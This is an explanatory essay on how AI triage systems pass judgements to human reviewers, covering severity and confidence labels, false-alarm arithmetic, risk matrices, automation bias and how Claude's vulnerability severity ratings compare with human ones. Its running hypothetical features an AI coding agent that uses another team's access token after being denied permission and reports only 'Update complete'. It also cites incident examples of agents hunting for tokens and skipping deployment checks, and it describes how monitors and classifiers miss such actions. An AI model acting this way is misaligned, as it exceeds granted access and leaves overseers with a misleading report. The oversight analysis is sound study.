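# How AI triage systems hand their judgements to human reviewers

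## What does an automated triage system pass to a human reviewer?

Triage means sorting cases by how urgently or how closely they need attention, as when a hospital nurse decides which patient the doctor sees first. Software now does similar sorting for chest X-rays, bug reports, bank transactions, immigration files, the activity logs of AI agents, and other cases that arrive faster than people can read them. It marks, or flags, cases that may need human attention. A person, the reviewer, then judges each flagged case and decides what to do about it. Passing the case to the reviewer is called the handoff, and everything the reviewer receives about that case is the handoff record.

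Nurses at Noora Health, a non-profit organisation in India, answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month over WhatsApp, most of them about pregnancy and newborn babies. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that sorts these messages. A language model turns each message into standard symptoms ("fits" becomes "seizure"), and rules written by clinicians determine whether the symptoms amount to an emergency. Since its launch, the system has sorted 152,421 messages and flagged 28,535 of them, or 18.7%.

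### From log to decision

In a hypothetical case, an engineer asks an AI coding agent (a language model that can run commands on a company's computers) to update a payment service and install the new version on a test server. The installation fails because the agent's account doesn't have permission to write to the server. The agent searches configuration files, finds an access token that belongs to another team's release tool, and uses it to finish the job. Its closing message to the engineer is "Update complete." The log of the run has 412 steps.

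Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists examples of agent behavior adapted from the AI company's internal incident log. One agent hit a login error and searched configuration files for other tokens. After a deployment failed a check, another agent retried it with an option that skips that check.

In the invented company the log goes first to a small, cheap classifier, whose only output is yes or no. It returns a yes at step 287, so what moves on is the full log plus one mark. A stronger model then processes the steps around the mark and fills in the handoff record:

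| Part of the record | Content in the invented case | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Circumvention of access controls | Whoever assigns cases to teams, and whoever counts them later |
| Severity level | High | Whoever orders the queue |
| Confidence level | 80% | The reviewer, and whoever sets the cut-off for flags |
| Briefing | "The agent used another team's token after the server refused its own account." | The reviewer |
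| Links to evidence | Steps 283 to 291 of the log | The reviewer, and any later auditor |

The record reaches a security engineer who has sixty other records waiting. She reads the briefing and opens only the linked steps rather than reading all 412. She concludes that the bypass was real but did little harm, since the server held only test data. She lowers the severity to medium, cancels the token and sends the case to the team that maintains the agent. She passes on only a verdict and the changed label, which together are shorter than the briefing she received.

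*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) recommends a similar tiered system for hospitals, with cheap models for routing, middling ones for broad screening, the best ones for doubtful cases and people for whatever remains risky or unresolved. This is meant to save reviewers' time, since a middling model that sends its many false alarms straight to people soon overwhelms them.

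### The parts of the record

A category is a label from a fixed list of defined options, known as a category scheme or taxonomy. It determines who receives the case, so "circumvention of access controls" goes to security and "faulty code" goes to the engineers. Severity is how bad the case would be if it were real, and confidence is how likely the system's judgement is to be right. The two must be kept separate because a minor problem that is probably real needs different handling from an unlikely disaster, even if a combined score ranks them equally.

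Computer security has gone furthest in standardising what reviewers receive. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework is a shared format for security data, and Tenzir's *Detection Finding* reproduces its template for a single alert. The template requires a severity level, defined by the action needed. At "low" the user decides whether to act; at "medium" someone must act, but the situation is not yet serious; "high" requires immediate action, and "critical" requires immediate action over a broad scope. Confidence and a free-text message are recommended but not required, so a supplier could send valid alerts that never indicate the detector's confidence.

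Other scales define severity by harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one from 0 to 10, on which 0 is a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 is damage like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company. The invented case would have low severity on this scale, since nothing broke, but could fairly have "high" severity on the security template, because an exposed token needs cancelling the same day.

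Confidence is similarly ambiguous. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, defines it as the likelihood, on a scale from 0 to 100, that a finding correctly identifies the issue it was meant to identify. In the template that Tenzir documents, it refers to the accuracy of the rule behind the alert. Under that definition, every alert from a rule that is right 60% of the time would have the same confidence, however obvious or doubtful the individual case. A separate question is calibration, or whether the stated confidence matches how often the machine is right.

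The briefing is a free-text account written for the reviewer, and it can include details that the labels cannot. The links let the reviewer check the briefing and provide provenance, a record of which source each statement came from. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), which deals with bank alerts about possible money laundering, adds a field for "unknowns" and tests whether the model uses it when evidence is incomplete or conflicting, or makes up the missing facts. For the coding agent, a useful entry would be "whether the other team had agreed to share its token".

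Some records also include the reviewer's answer. The security template has a verdict field whose options include false positive, benign, duplicate and insufficient data, and it can keep the supplier's original severity beside the reviewer's corrected one. Without both severities, nobody can later work out how often the machine and the reviewer disagreed.

### Close, act or send

A triage system can send a case to a person, close it so that nobody looks at it, or act on it directly.

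In radiology, the main appeal of automated triage is closing cases without human review. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews eleven studies of software that sets aside normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. The share set aside ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%, and was 54.8% in the one large study on a live stream of patients.

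In auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, a classifier blocks a dangerous command before it runs and returns the reason to the agent, which usually finds a safer route. The system stops and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the invented company had used something similar, the classifier might have blocked the token search, and the engineer might never have heard about it.

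Escalating a case, or sending it to a person, matters most when the case is doubtful, but models can be poor at recognising doubtful cases. *PSEBench* (2026) tested language models on patient-safety events, including 257 cases that the reporting statute leaves undecided and that a person ought to see. Ten models each marked more than 65% of these as reportable. One medical model, MedGemma 27B, marked 98.4% as reportable and never answered "uncertain". A system built on such a model passes doubtful cases to reviewers without marking them as doubtful, even though it looks cautious. For messages from patients, *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) proposes that a clinician see every urgent message and every message on which the models disagree, while software might one day close low-risk messages under audit.

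The reviewer never sees the cases the system closes, so she can notice a false alarm but not a missed case. Some designs avoid this problem by not closing any cases. Under a US regulation reproduced by FindLaw, radiology triage software may notify clinicians of urgent images but does not remove any case from the reading queue. At Noora Health, nurses can mark missed emergencies as well as false alarms.

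When a triage system also passes on the cases it judges normal, reviewers can catch some of its misses. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes German breast screening in which software tagged 262,055 of 461,818 examinations as normal, and radiologists still read them all. Forty-five of the examinations tagged normal led to a confirmed cancer. If the software had closed them without review, those 45 would have gone undetected at that screening, and nobody would have known the number. The count is a minimum, because it leaves out any cancer that the software and the radiologists both missed.

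### Why a good system still sends mostly false alarms

Recall and precision measure how well a triage system sorts cases. Recall is the share of serious cases that the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are serious.

Suppose 100 cases in 1,000,000 are serious, and a system catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 95 true flags and 9,999 false ones (1% of 999,900), or 10,094 in all. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 95 divided by 10,094, or just under 1%.

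At three minutes a case, reading all one million cases would take a reviewer 50,000 hours, or more than 25 years of full-time work. Reading only the flagged ones takes about 505 hours, or three months. About one in 106 flagged cases is serious, compared with one in 10,000 overall. However, the system also closed five serious cases among the 989,906 it didn't flag. Spot checks would hardly ever find them, because an auditor would have to read nearly 200,000 closed cases on average to find one.

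In general, if p is the share of cases that are serious, r the recall and f the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

When serious cases are much rarer than false alarms, better recall barely raises precision. In the example, perfect recall would still leave precision just under 1%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to almost 9%.

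Rates like these are common in screening. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* reports that more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer. In a review, Vasilev and colleagues give counts for 1,309,443 chest X-rays from visa centres in the United Arab Emirates. Software flagged 18,883 of the 19,632 abnormal ones, a recall of 96.2%, but it also flagged 354,308 normal ones, so its precision was about 5%. A high share of closed cases does not by itself show that software performs well. In an Indian study from the same review, 99.8% of cases needed no radiologist and the software wrongly flagged only 4 X-rays in a million, but it missed 1,011 of 3,033 abnormal ones.

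A single system can trade false alarms for misses. Auto mode's first filter wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second check cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. The 17% figure is rough because it comes from only 52 real incidents.

### Signature or review

A reviewer who has opened a hundred false alarms in a row is likely to expect another. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for language-model applications, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) distinguish ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the person questions the evidence and the reasoning. They report repeated warnings that substantive review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or when the machine's text is fluent enough. They also note that most evaluations of human oversight took place under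 simulated conditions. Zabolotnii and colleagues cite work in which both patients and clinicians overrated confident, well-phrased output.

Anthropic has published data on how human review weakens over repeated prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single action, but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the 97% alone is weak evidence of careless approval. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so careful engineers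 may well refuse more often. Anthropic also published the result in support of replacing the prompts with auto mode. These caveats less easily explain the decline over a session.

The form on the reviewer's screen can also encourage them to accept recommendations. The UK Home Office uses a tool named IPIC to recommend immigration cases for particular decisions or enforcement action. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, the campaign group's reading of documents it obtained from the government, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. The Home Office, as quoted by the UK data protection regulator, the ICO, says that a member of staff considers every recommendation and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Both accounts can be true, because even without a target, an official with a backlog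 may prefer to accept a recommendation to avoid writing an explanation.

In the invented case, a reviewer who only read the briefing and clicked "confirmed" would be signing the verdict without reviewing it, since a review would mean opening steps 283 to 291. The verdict field would look the same either way. Even reviewers who open the steps may follow the machine's output against other evidence, a tendency known as automation bias.

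### Inconsistent categories, lost information

Even a careful reviewer can miss problems, because she sees only what the system passes to her. Another model, or the same model a week later, might file the coding agent's behaviour under "credential misuse" with medium severity. The case would then go to a different team, lower in the queue, and the quarterly count of circumvented controls would be one too low. People also label cases inconsistently. When two Noora Health clinicians independently labelled 769 messages as emergency or not, using the same patient details, Jagga and colleagues found that they agreed on 83%, even with only two labels to choose from.

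The record can also leave out information the reviewer needs. Suppose that at step 40 the engineer had typed "use whatever access you need". Whether the agent broke a rule or followed an instruction would depend on that line, but it lies far outside the linked steps, and the category, severity and confidence would look the same without it. Auto mode's classifier has trouble with the same question. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger correctly but misjudged whether something the user had said amounted to permission.

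## What is lost when a case is reduced to a category?

If the company in the invented case had deleted its log, nobody could have worked out from "circumvention of access controls, high, 80%" that the instruction typed at step 40 was "use whatever access you need". The data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, describes this kind of loss and applies to labels, scores and written summaries.

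Let Y be the fact the reviewer wants to know, such as whether the agent broke a rule. Let X be the evidence in the log, and L the label that a system computes from X. If L depends on Y only through X (in symbols, Y → X → L), then

I(Y; L) ≤ I(Y; X).

Here I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, usually measured in bits. A label never carries more information about the case than the evidence behind it, and it carries as much only if it keeps everything in the evidence that bears on Y. By the same reasoning, nothing computed from the label alone can carry more information about the case than the label does.

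If a system also looks up the agent's earlier runs, its label may carry information that the log lacks. Training on a million logs may help a model extract more from this one than the engineer can, but whatever it extracts about this case still comes from the log.

Mutual information doesn't measure whether anyone decides better, but in 1951 the statistician David Blackwell proved a matching result for decisions. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other without looking at the case again, for instance by merging values or adding noise. An ideal decision maker never does better on average with the garbling than with the original, whatever she is deciding and however serious each kind of mistake is, because she could always garble the original herself and act on the result. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if one signal is at least as good as another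 for every possible decision, the other is a garbling of it. Many pairs of signals can't be ranked this way. For example, a severity level is more useful than a category for ordering a queue, but less useful for choosing the team.

### The price of a "medium" label

Suppose a system scores 100 cases and labels them all "medium", though fifty have a 25% chance of harm and fifty have a 55% chance. A review prevents the harm but counts as a loss of 0.4, while a harm that nobody prevents counts as a loss of 1. Reviewing a case is therefore worthwhile when its chance of harm is above 40%.

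A reviewer who has the scores checks only the riskier fifty. The reviews cost 50 × 0.4 = 20 and the expected harm from the other fifty is 50 × 0.25 = 12.5, for a total of 32.5. With the label alone, she knows only that the average chance is 40%. Checking every case costs 100 × 0.4 = 40, checking none costs 27.5 + 12.5 = 40, and checking a random half also costs 40. Having only the label therefore raises her expected cost by 7.5, or 23%, although the scores it replaced carried only about 0.07 bits of information per case.

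The size of the loss depends on the price of a review:

| Cost of one review | Expected cost with scores | Expected cost with the label alone | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 27.5 | 30 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 32.5 | 40 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

If the reviewer's cut-off is 0.2, she should check every case in the bin, and if it is 0.6, she should check none, so seeing the scores would not change her decision. Losing the scores matters only when her cut-off falls inside the bin. A scheme built for a single decision can therefore be harmless if its boundaries fall where the action changes. Defining severity by the response needed, as the security template does, is roughly an attempt at this. But the person who orders the queue and the person who counts cases at the end of the quarter use the same label, and their cut-offs may be different. The reviewer's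 own cut-off also changes when half her team is on holiday and each review delays another.

The scores lose information too. If the reviewer knew which cases would cause harm, she would check only those, about 40 of them, at a cost of 16. The gap between 32.5 and 16 is larger than the gap between label and score, and the log may contain some of the information needed to close it.

### Likelihood and severity on a grid

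Somebody has to combine severity and confidence to decide which cases come first. Organisations have long set priorities with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each cell has a priority, often shown as green, yellow or red. A queue sorted by severity level and confidence level is much the same grid, with the machine's confidence in place of likelihood.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined the mathematics of risk matrices, which were by then popular in fields from counter-terrorism to road building. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks can receive identical ratings, an effect known as range compression. A single ticked box on an abuse report, such as "Generative AI", can likewise cover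 very different cases. Matrix ratings also depend on interpretation, so two users may rate the same risk in opposite ways.

The Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the geometry behind the errors. If risk is likelihood times severity, hazards of equal risk lie along a curve that slopes downwards, since a hazard that is twice as severe but half as likely carries the same risk. The borders between cells are horizontal or vertical, so they can't follow the curves.

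Cox therefore set three weaker requirements. Every red hazard should be riskier than every green one. Any path from green to red along which likelihood and severity both rise should pass through a cell of another colour. Equal risks should have the same colour, at least at the red and green extremes. On a three-by-three grid with three colours, the only colouring that meets these requirements makes the left column and bottom row green, the top right cell red, and the other three cells yellow.

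Even that grid misranks some hazards. If both axes run from 0 to 1 in equal thirds, a hazard with likelihood 0.3 and severity 1 has a risk of 0.30 and lands in a green cell, while a hazard with 0.35 on both axes has a risk of about 0.12 and lands in a yellow one. In a triage queue, a possible catastrophe with weak evidence would then wait behind a middling problem with less than half its expected harm. Many grids in use are worse. A review in JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, found inconsistently coloured grids in most of the papers it examined, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

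Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, describes Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably count as frequent, but the small leak is rated medium because each spill has negligible severity, while the large one is rated high. Over a week, the small leak loses 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the other. The comparison assumes that damage grows in proportion to the amount spilled, and someone worried about a sudden spill into a stream could defend rating the large leak higher. Triage systems could still miss cumulative harm because they usually rate one case at a time. An agent that makes the same small unauthorised change hundreds of times a day could generate hundreds of "low" records and no "high" one.

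A risk matrix's ranking becomes worse than chance when likelihood tends to fall as severity rises. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe Cox's demonstration on a two-by-two grid, in which likelihood equals a constant minus severity. Suppose the constant is 0.75 and the border between low and high is 0.5 on both axes. A hazard with likelihood 0.60 and severity 0.15 has a risk (likelihood times severity) of 0.09, and the grid rates it medium because one of its values is high. A hazard with likelihood 0.40 and severity 0.35 has a greater risk, 0.14, but the grid rates it low because neither value is high. Along the whole line, every "medium" hazard has a risk below 0.125 and every "low" one has a risk of 0.125 or more. The grid therefore ranks every such pair in the wrong order, whereas a coin toss would be right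 half the time.

Vatanpour and colleagues expect the underlying pattern to be common because organisations try hardest to prevent their worst accidents. Flags on AI agents might also show it if small breaches are easy to recognise and serious ones are ambiguous, though this is conjecture.

### In defence of grids

Two-by-two grids are rare in practice, and Cox's line is an extreme case. Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the same failure in real data, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996 for twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, so the conditions for the failure were present. Range compression did occur, with the "low" category holding risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. But the infections rated medium carried higher risks than those rated low. Inversions appeared only when the researchers added four artificial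 hazards, generated from a curve they had fitted to the data. They concluded that organisations should keep using the grids to start discussions, but not to make decisions. The test was small, and the severity scores, which ran from 10 to 100,000, rested on the researchers' own judgement.

Grids also combine different kinds of harm. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows one grid to cover injuries, environmental damage, financial loss and reputation, provided that the user can express them all in common terms. Most of the difficulty remains, because someone still has to decide how much damage to reputation equals one injury.

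In *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, Wall (2011) rejects a defence practitioners often give for using grids, that they have no reliable numbers. Wall argues that experts who can't estimate a probability don't become reliable by choosing a word for it, since people attach very different probabilities to the same words, and would rather have the experts help build a quantitative model. The defence is weaker still for automated triage, where the classifier has often already produced a number, trustworthy or not, that is lost when only the label is passed on.

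Wall also objects that a grid leaves out the decision maker's preferences. In an example about earthquake damage, one decision maker treats a total cost of 20 as normal and finds the risk significant, while another with the same forecast treats anything up to 28 as normal and does not. A supplier who fixes the colours in advance chooses a cut-off for the reviewer, perhaps without knowing what her reviews cost. Differences like these are one reason models and reviewers give the same case different severity levels.

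*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments in which 2,699 people answered questions about hypothetical floods. People did not always understand the risks better from a grid than from a short text. The grids worked better when the axis labels showed how steeply the scale rose. The experiments were modelled on the UK's National Risk Register, where each level of likelihood is five times the one below it, so level 5 is 625 times level 1. Labels such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 helped people compare risks, whereas 1 to 5 hid the difference. The labels "low", "medium" and "high" also hide it. Sutherland and colleagues also note that most published criticism concerns grids with numbers on their axes, and that researchers have hardly studied purely verbal ones.

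### Reviewers who are not ideal

Blackwell's result assumes a reader who makes perfect use of whatever she receives. But the engineer with sixty records waiting won't read 412 steps for each of them, so a label may help her more than a full log. She may also misuse what she does read.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, separate what a signal is worth from what people get out of it. They define the value of a signal S, written v(S), as the amount by which ideal use of S would reduce the expected loss. In the binning example, the scores are worth 7.5 and the "medium" label nothing. For one common way of scoring probability forecasts, v(S) is exactly the mutual information between the signal and the truth. If the person already has information H, what the machine's signal A adds is its marginal value,

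v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H).

For squared error and similar measures of loss, Amin and colleagues prove that

realised benefit = v(A | H) − cost of misuse,

where the cost of misuse is the average distance between the ideal decision and the one the person makes. When the misuse costs more than the information is worth, the person would have decided better without the machine.

A machine's accuracy alone is a poor guide to its value in a handoff. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one positive result, the chance of disease is only 6.5%, perhaps too low to justify treatment. If both give a positive result and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 83.1%. But if the AI merely reproduces the doctor's reading of the same X-ray, its agreement adds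 no information and the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who takes that agreement for an independent second opinion will be badly overconfident.

Treating two signals as independent when they share evidence is called correlation neglect, and it can make extra information harmful. In the simplest version of the model, the true seriousness of a case varies around a known average with variance 1, the reviewer's reading has an error of variance 1, and the machine repeats her reading exactly. Her average squared error is 0.50 if she ignores the machine and 0.56 if she counts the repetition as new evidence. The model predicts that even people who double-count benefit when the machine has mostly different evidence. With moderate overlap, a strong machine helps and a weak one does harm. With high overlap, either the person alone or the machine alone does better than the two together. The engineer in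 the invented case could make this mistake, because she reads the briefing and then steps 283 to 291, which the system used to write it, so agreement between them is hardly independent confirmation.

These results come from a model of human behaviour, but *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested on real people whether a coarser signal helps. Participants judged whether statements were true or false with the help of an AI's probability that each was true. The researchers measured how often people were right at each probability and used this to predict the effect of merging scores. Replacing 25% and 55% with a single 40%, for example, helps only if people are more accurate at 40% than on average at the two separate values. The experiment found that people were less accurate at merged values, and among the designs that left every decision to a person,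 disclosing the full probability was best.

The full probability was only very slightly better than a three-level "stoplight", though, and both were clearly better than no AI assistance. The researchers' plan for this round, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 participants to each judge eight statements under each condition, so a large difference would probably have shown up. They expressed the three levels as probabilities to keep the wording from influencing people. The result therefore supports using few levels, but it is weaker support for using words such as "high", which readers have to interpret.

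Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, which is the usual argument for withholding detail, but the effect was too small to outweigh the benefit of the information. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 study by Dreyfuss and Hoong, in which a plain two-way recommendation worked better than full disclosure. The people in that study knew nothing the AI didn't, so the best policy would have been to let the AI decide, and a coarse signal may help most in cases like this, where the reviewer has little to add.

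### Measuring what reaches the decision

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, use records of past decisions to estimate the marginal value of a signal. They train one statistical model to predict the truth from people's decisions alone, and another to predict it from those decisions plus the machine's signal. They then compare the results of making the best decision based on each prediction. The difference is the value of the information in the signal that people had not used. The method needs cases with known outcomes, but a triage team knows the outcomes of only some of the cases it reviewed and almost none of those the system closed.

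Applying the method to data on deepfake detection, in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine, shows how much value can be lost after the handoff. The AI's predictions held about 65% of the value that ideal use of all the available information would have produced, while people's unaided judgements held about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions before giving a final answer, their answers held about 30%, less than half the value of the predictions themselves. A finer score would not necessarily have reduced this loss.

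Guo and colleagues compared five AI models with radiologists' written reports on a set of chest X-rays, using blood tests as the standard of truth. They found that each model added information to the reports, and that the reports added information to each model. A hospital that kept only the model's score would lose part of what the radiologists had seen.

Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 421 people estimated house prices, first alone and then with help from one of two AIs. The AIs were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%, but one used two features of the houses that the researchers had disguised so that people could not interpret them. By the researchers' measure, this AI offered roughly twice as much information that people lacked. Yet it reduced their errors only slightly more than the other AI did (6.24 percentage points against 5.96), and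 the uncertainty ranges overlap.

The better-informed AI reduced errors by 6.94 points when the screen highlighted the features that gave it information people lacked, compared with 5.96 points when people saw only its prediction. A standard explanation, which showed how much each feature had moved the prediction, did no better than the prediction alone. The researchers had built the information gap into the task, so the gain may be smaller in ordinary work. For the coding agent, a comparable handoff would point the engineer to step 40, since she can already work out from the linked steps that the agent used someone else's token.

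## Why do a model and its reviewers rate the same case differently?

The engineer in the invented case lowered "high" to "medium" because she knew the server held only test data. Software security has a large public record of real disagreements like hers. Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) in open-source software, and it publishes figures on how Claude and human reviewers rate their severity.

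### Three ratings for one flaw

When Claude suspects a flaw, it writes a report and rates the severity as low, medium, high or critical. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the flaw, decides whether it is real, rates it again and writes a report for the project's maintainers, the people who look after the code. The maintainers may add a third rating, usually in a public advisory. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) states that Claude's rating comes from its first analysis, before any outside review. Some flaws go straight to maintainers who have asked for unchecked findings.

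On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real, or 94.2%. "Real" is defined broadly here and includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. A real flaw can also be much less serious than Claude rated it.

The first published figures on severity showed close agreement between a model and its reviewers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. Expert contractors checked 198 of the model's reports by hand. They chose the same severity as the model in 89% of them and came within one level in 98%.

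Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports a later analysis by Echo, a software security company, of 27 flaws that had received public identifiers. The model had rated eight of them critical, 15 high and four medium, while maintainers and independent scorers rated one critical, 16 high, eight medium and two low. Fourteen of the model's ratings were wrong by their scoring, 13 of them too high, and they confirmed only one of its eight critical ratings.

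### What the code doesn't show

Two of the downgrades, both scored with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), show how this happens. In this industry standard, a scorer answers set questions about the attack and the damage, and a formula turns the answers into a number from 0 to 10. Scores under 4 are low, 4 to 6.9 medium, 7 to 8.9 high, and 9 or above critical.

Temporal Server keeps track of long-running business processes, called workflows. Users who share a cluster of servers each have a separate area, called a namespace. A bug let someone in one namespace delete or reset workflows in another, and Claude rated it critical. NVD's *CVE-2026-5199 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, says the attacker needs write access to a namespace on the same cluster and must know or guess the identifiers of the victim's workflows. The server must also be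 configured to give its internal components access across namespaces. Temporal scored the flaw 2.3, or low, because it considered the attack complex and the damage limited. The conditions for an attack make "critical" hard to defend, although Temporal was rating its own product, and a customer whose workflows had been deleted might rate the damage higher.

MinIO is a system for storing files across many machines. Claude rated a flaw in it critical, an outside firm rated it high, and MinIO settled on medium. The flaw lets a caller read files outside the storage folders, but according to NVD's *CVE-2026-42600 Detail*, the caller must already hold the root credential for the whole cluster and can only read files.

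The CVSS score depends heavily on that one fact. The version 3.1 scoring reproduced in *CVE-2026-42600* (2026) describes an attack that is easy to carry out over the network, requires high privileges, and causes a serious loss of confidentiality but no other damage. This gives 4.9, the score listed in CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-42600*. Changing only the privileges required from "high" to "none" raises the score to 7.5, which is rated high. If the scorer also assumes that the attacker can alter data and shut the system down, the score reaches 9.8. Someone who had read the faulty function without knowing which credential protects it could easily make the mistake of choosing "none" for privileges.

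Anthropic gives a similar explanation for the gap. Maintainers often have severity rules specific to their project, which Claude can't see when it rates a flaw. The firms take those rules into account, so their ratings tend to be lower.

Sometimes the context that the model lacks is public. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, reports that only one of the five findings the model had marked as "confirmed" vulnerabilities turned out to be one, and its severity was low. Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. In another batch of 45 AI-reported findings, which Stenberg discusses on daniel.haxx.se, the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as just bugs.

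People also tend to assume the worst when they lack information. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Talos as of 01/03/2026* (2026) compares the database's scores with those of Talos, Cisco's security research group. For one flaw, Talos recorded that the attack requires local access, some privileges and an action by the user. The NVD analyst had too little information to tell how the attack works, and so entered a network attack that requires no privileges or user action.

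### How much agreement is chance?

If nearly every flaw that reviewers receive is serious, two people who never looked at the flaws could still agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

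Suppose a model and a reviewer rate the same 200 flaws, and each rates 90% of them "high" and the rest "medium". By chance, both would rate a flaw "high" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and "medium" in 1%, so p_e is 82%. If they agree on 89%, kappa is (0.89 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.39. They would agree on 169 "high" ratings and nine "medium" ones, so the reviewer would confirm fewer than half of the model's 20 "medium" ratings, despite agreeing with it on 89% of all the flaws.

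The April figure could have the same weakness, because Anthropic sent only the most severe bugs for human review. Carlini and colleagues did not publish the distribution of ratings, so readers can't calculate kappa for that figure. In Echo's set of 27 cases, agreement was 48% against 38% expected by chance. This gives a kappa of about 0.16, which is close to chance, though 27 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

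The dashboard has a much larger comparison, between Claude and the outside firms:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude and the firms agreed on 88.0% of these 1,868 flaws. Chance would produce only 46% agreement, so it doesn't explain this result. Kappa is about 0.78, which most researchers would call substantial agreement. But the firms kept 96% of Claude's "high" ratings and only 56% of its "critical" ones, and they lowered 14 of the "critical" flaws to "low". Kappa counts those 14 like any other disagreement, although they matter more to a reviewer who has put all other work aside to deal with one.

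### Which cases get counted

In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 1,752 flaws that Claude had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from the outside firms, found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were high or critical. In the November table, the firms rated 96% of such flaws high or critical. False alarms explain only part of the gap, since excluding them raises the May figure to only 69%.

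Claude may have become better at rating, since the later figures include newer models. But the table covers less than a third of the flaws that the firms had confirmed by November. It includes only flaws on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, which lists those the company has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic prioritizes high and critical ones. If a firm lowers a flaw from high to medium, the flaw may take longer to enter the ledger, and the table leaves out the disagreement until it does.

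Echo's 27 flaws were selected differently from those behind the April and November figures, since they were among the first to be published. The April and November figures also compare Claude's ratings with those of firms that Anthropic engages, whereas Echo compared them with ratings from maintainers and independent scorers. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, points out in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger omits the CVSS answers behind each rating. Claude, the firms and the maintainers may not have used the same rating method.

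Anchoring, the tendency to shift one's judgement towards a label one has already seen, may also help explain the firms' closer agreement. Anthropic doesn't say whether the firms see Claude's rating before choosing theirs. They changed 44% of the "critical" ratings, so they weren't simply copying, but even slight anchoring would raise kappa. Anthropic could measure the effect by withholding Claude's rating from a random half of the reports.

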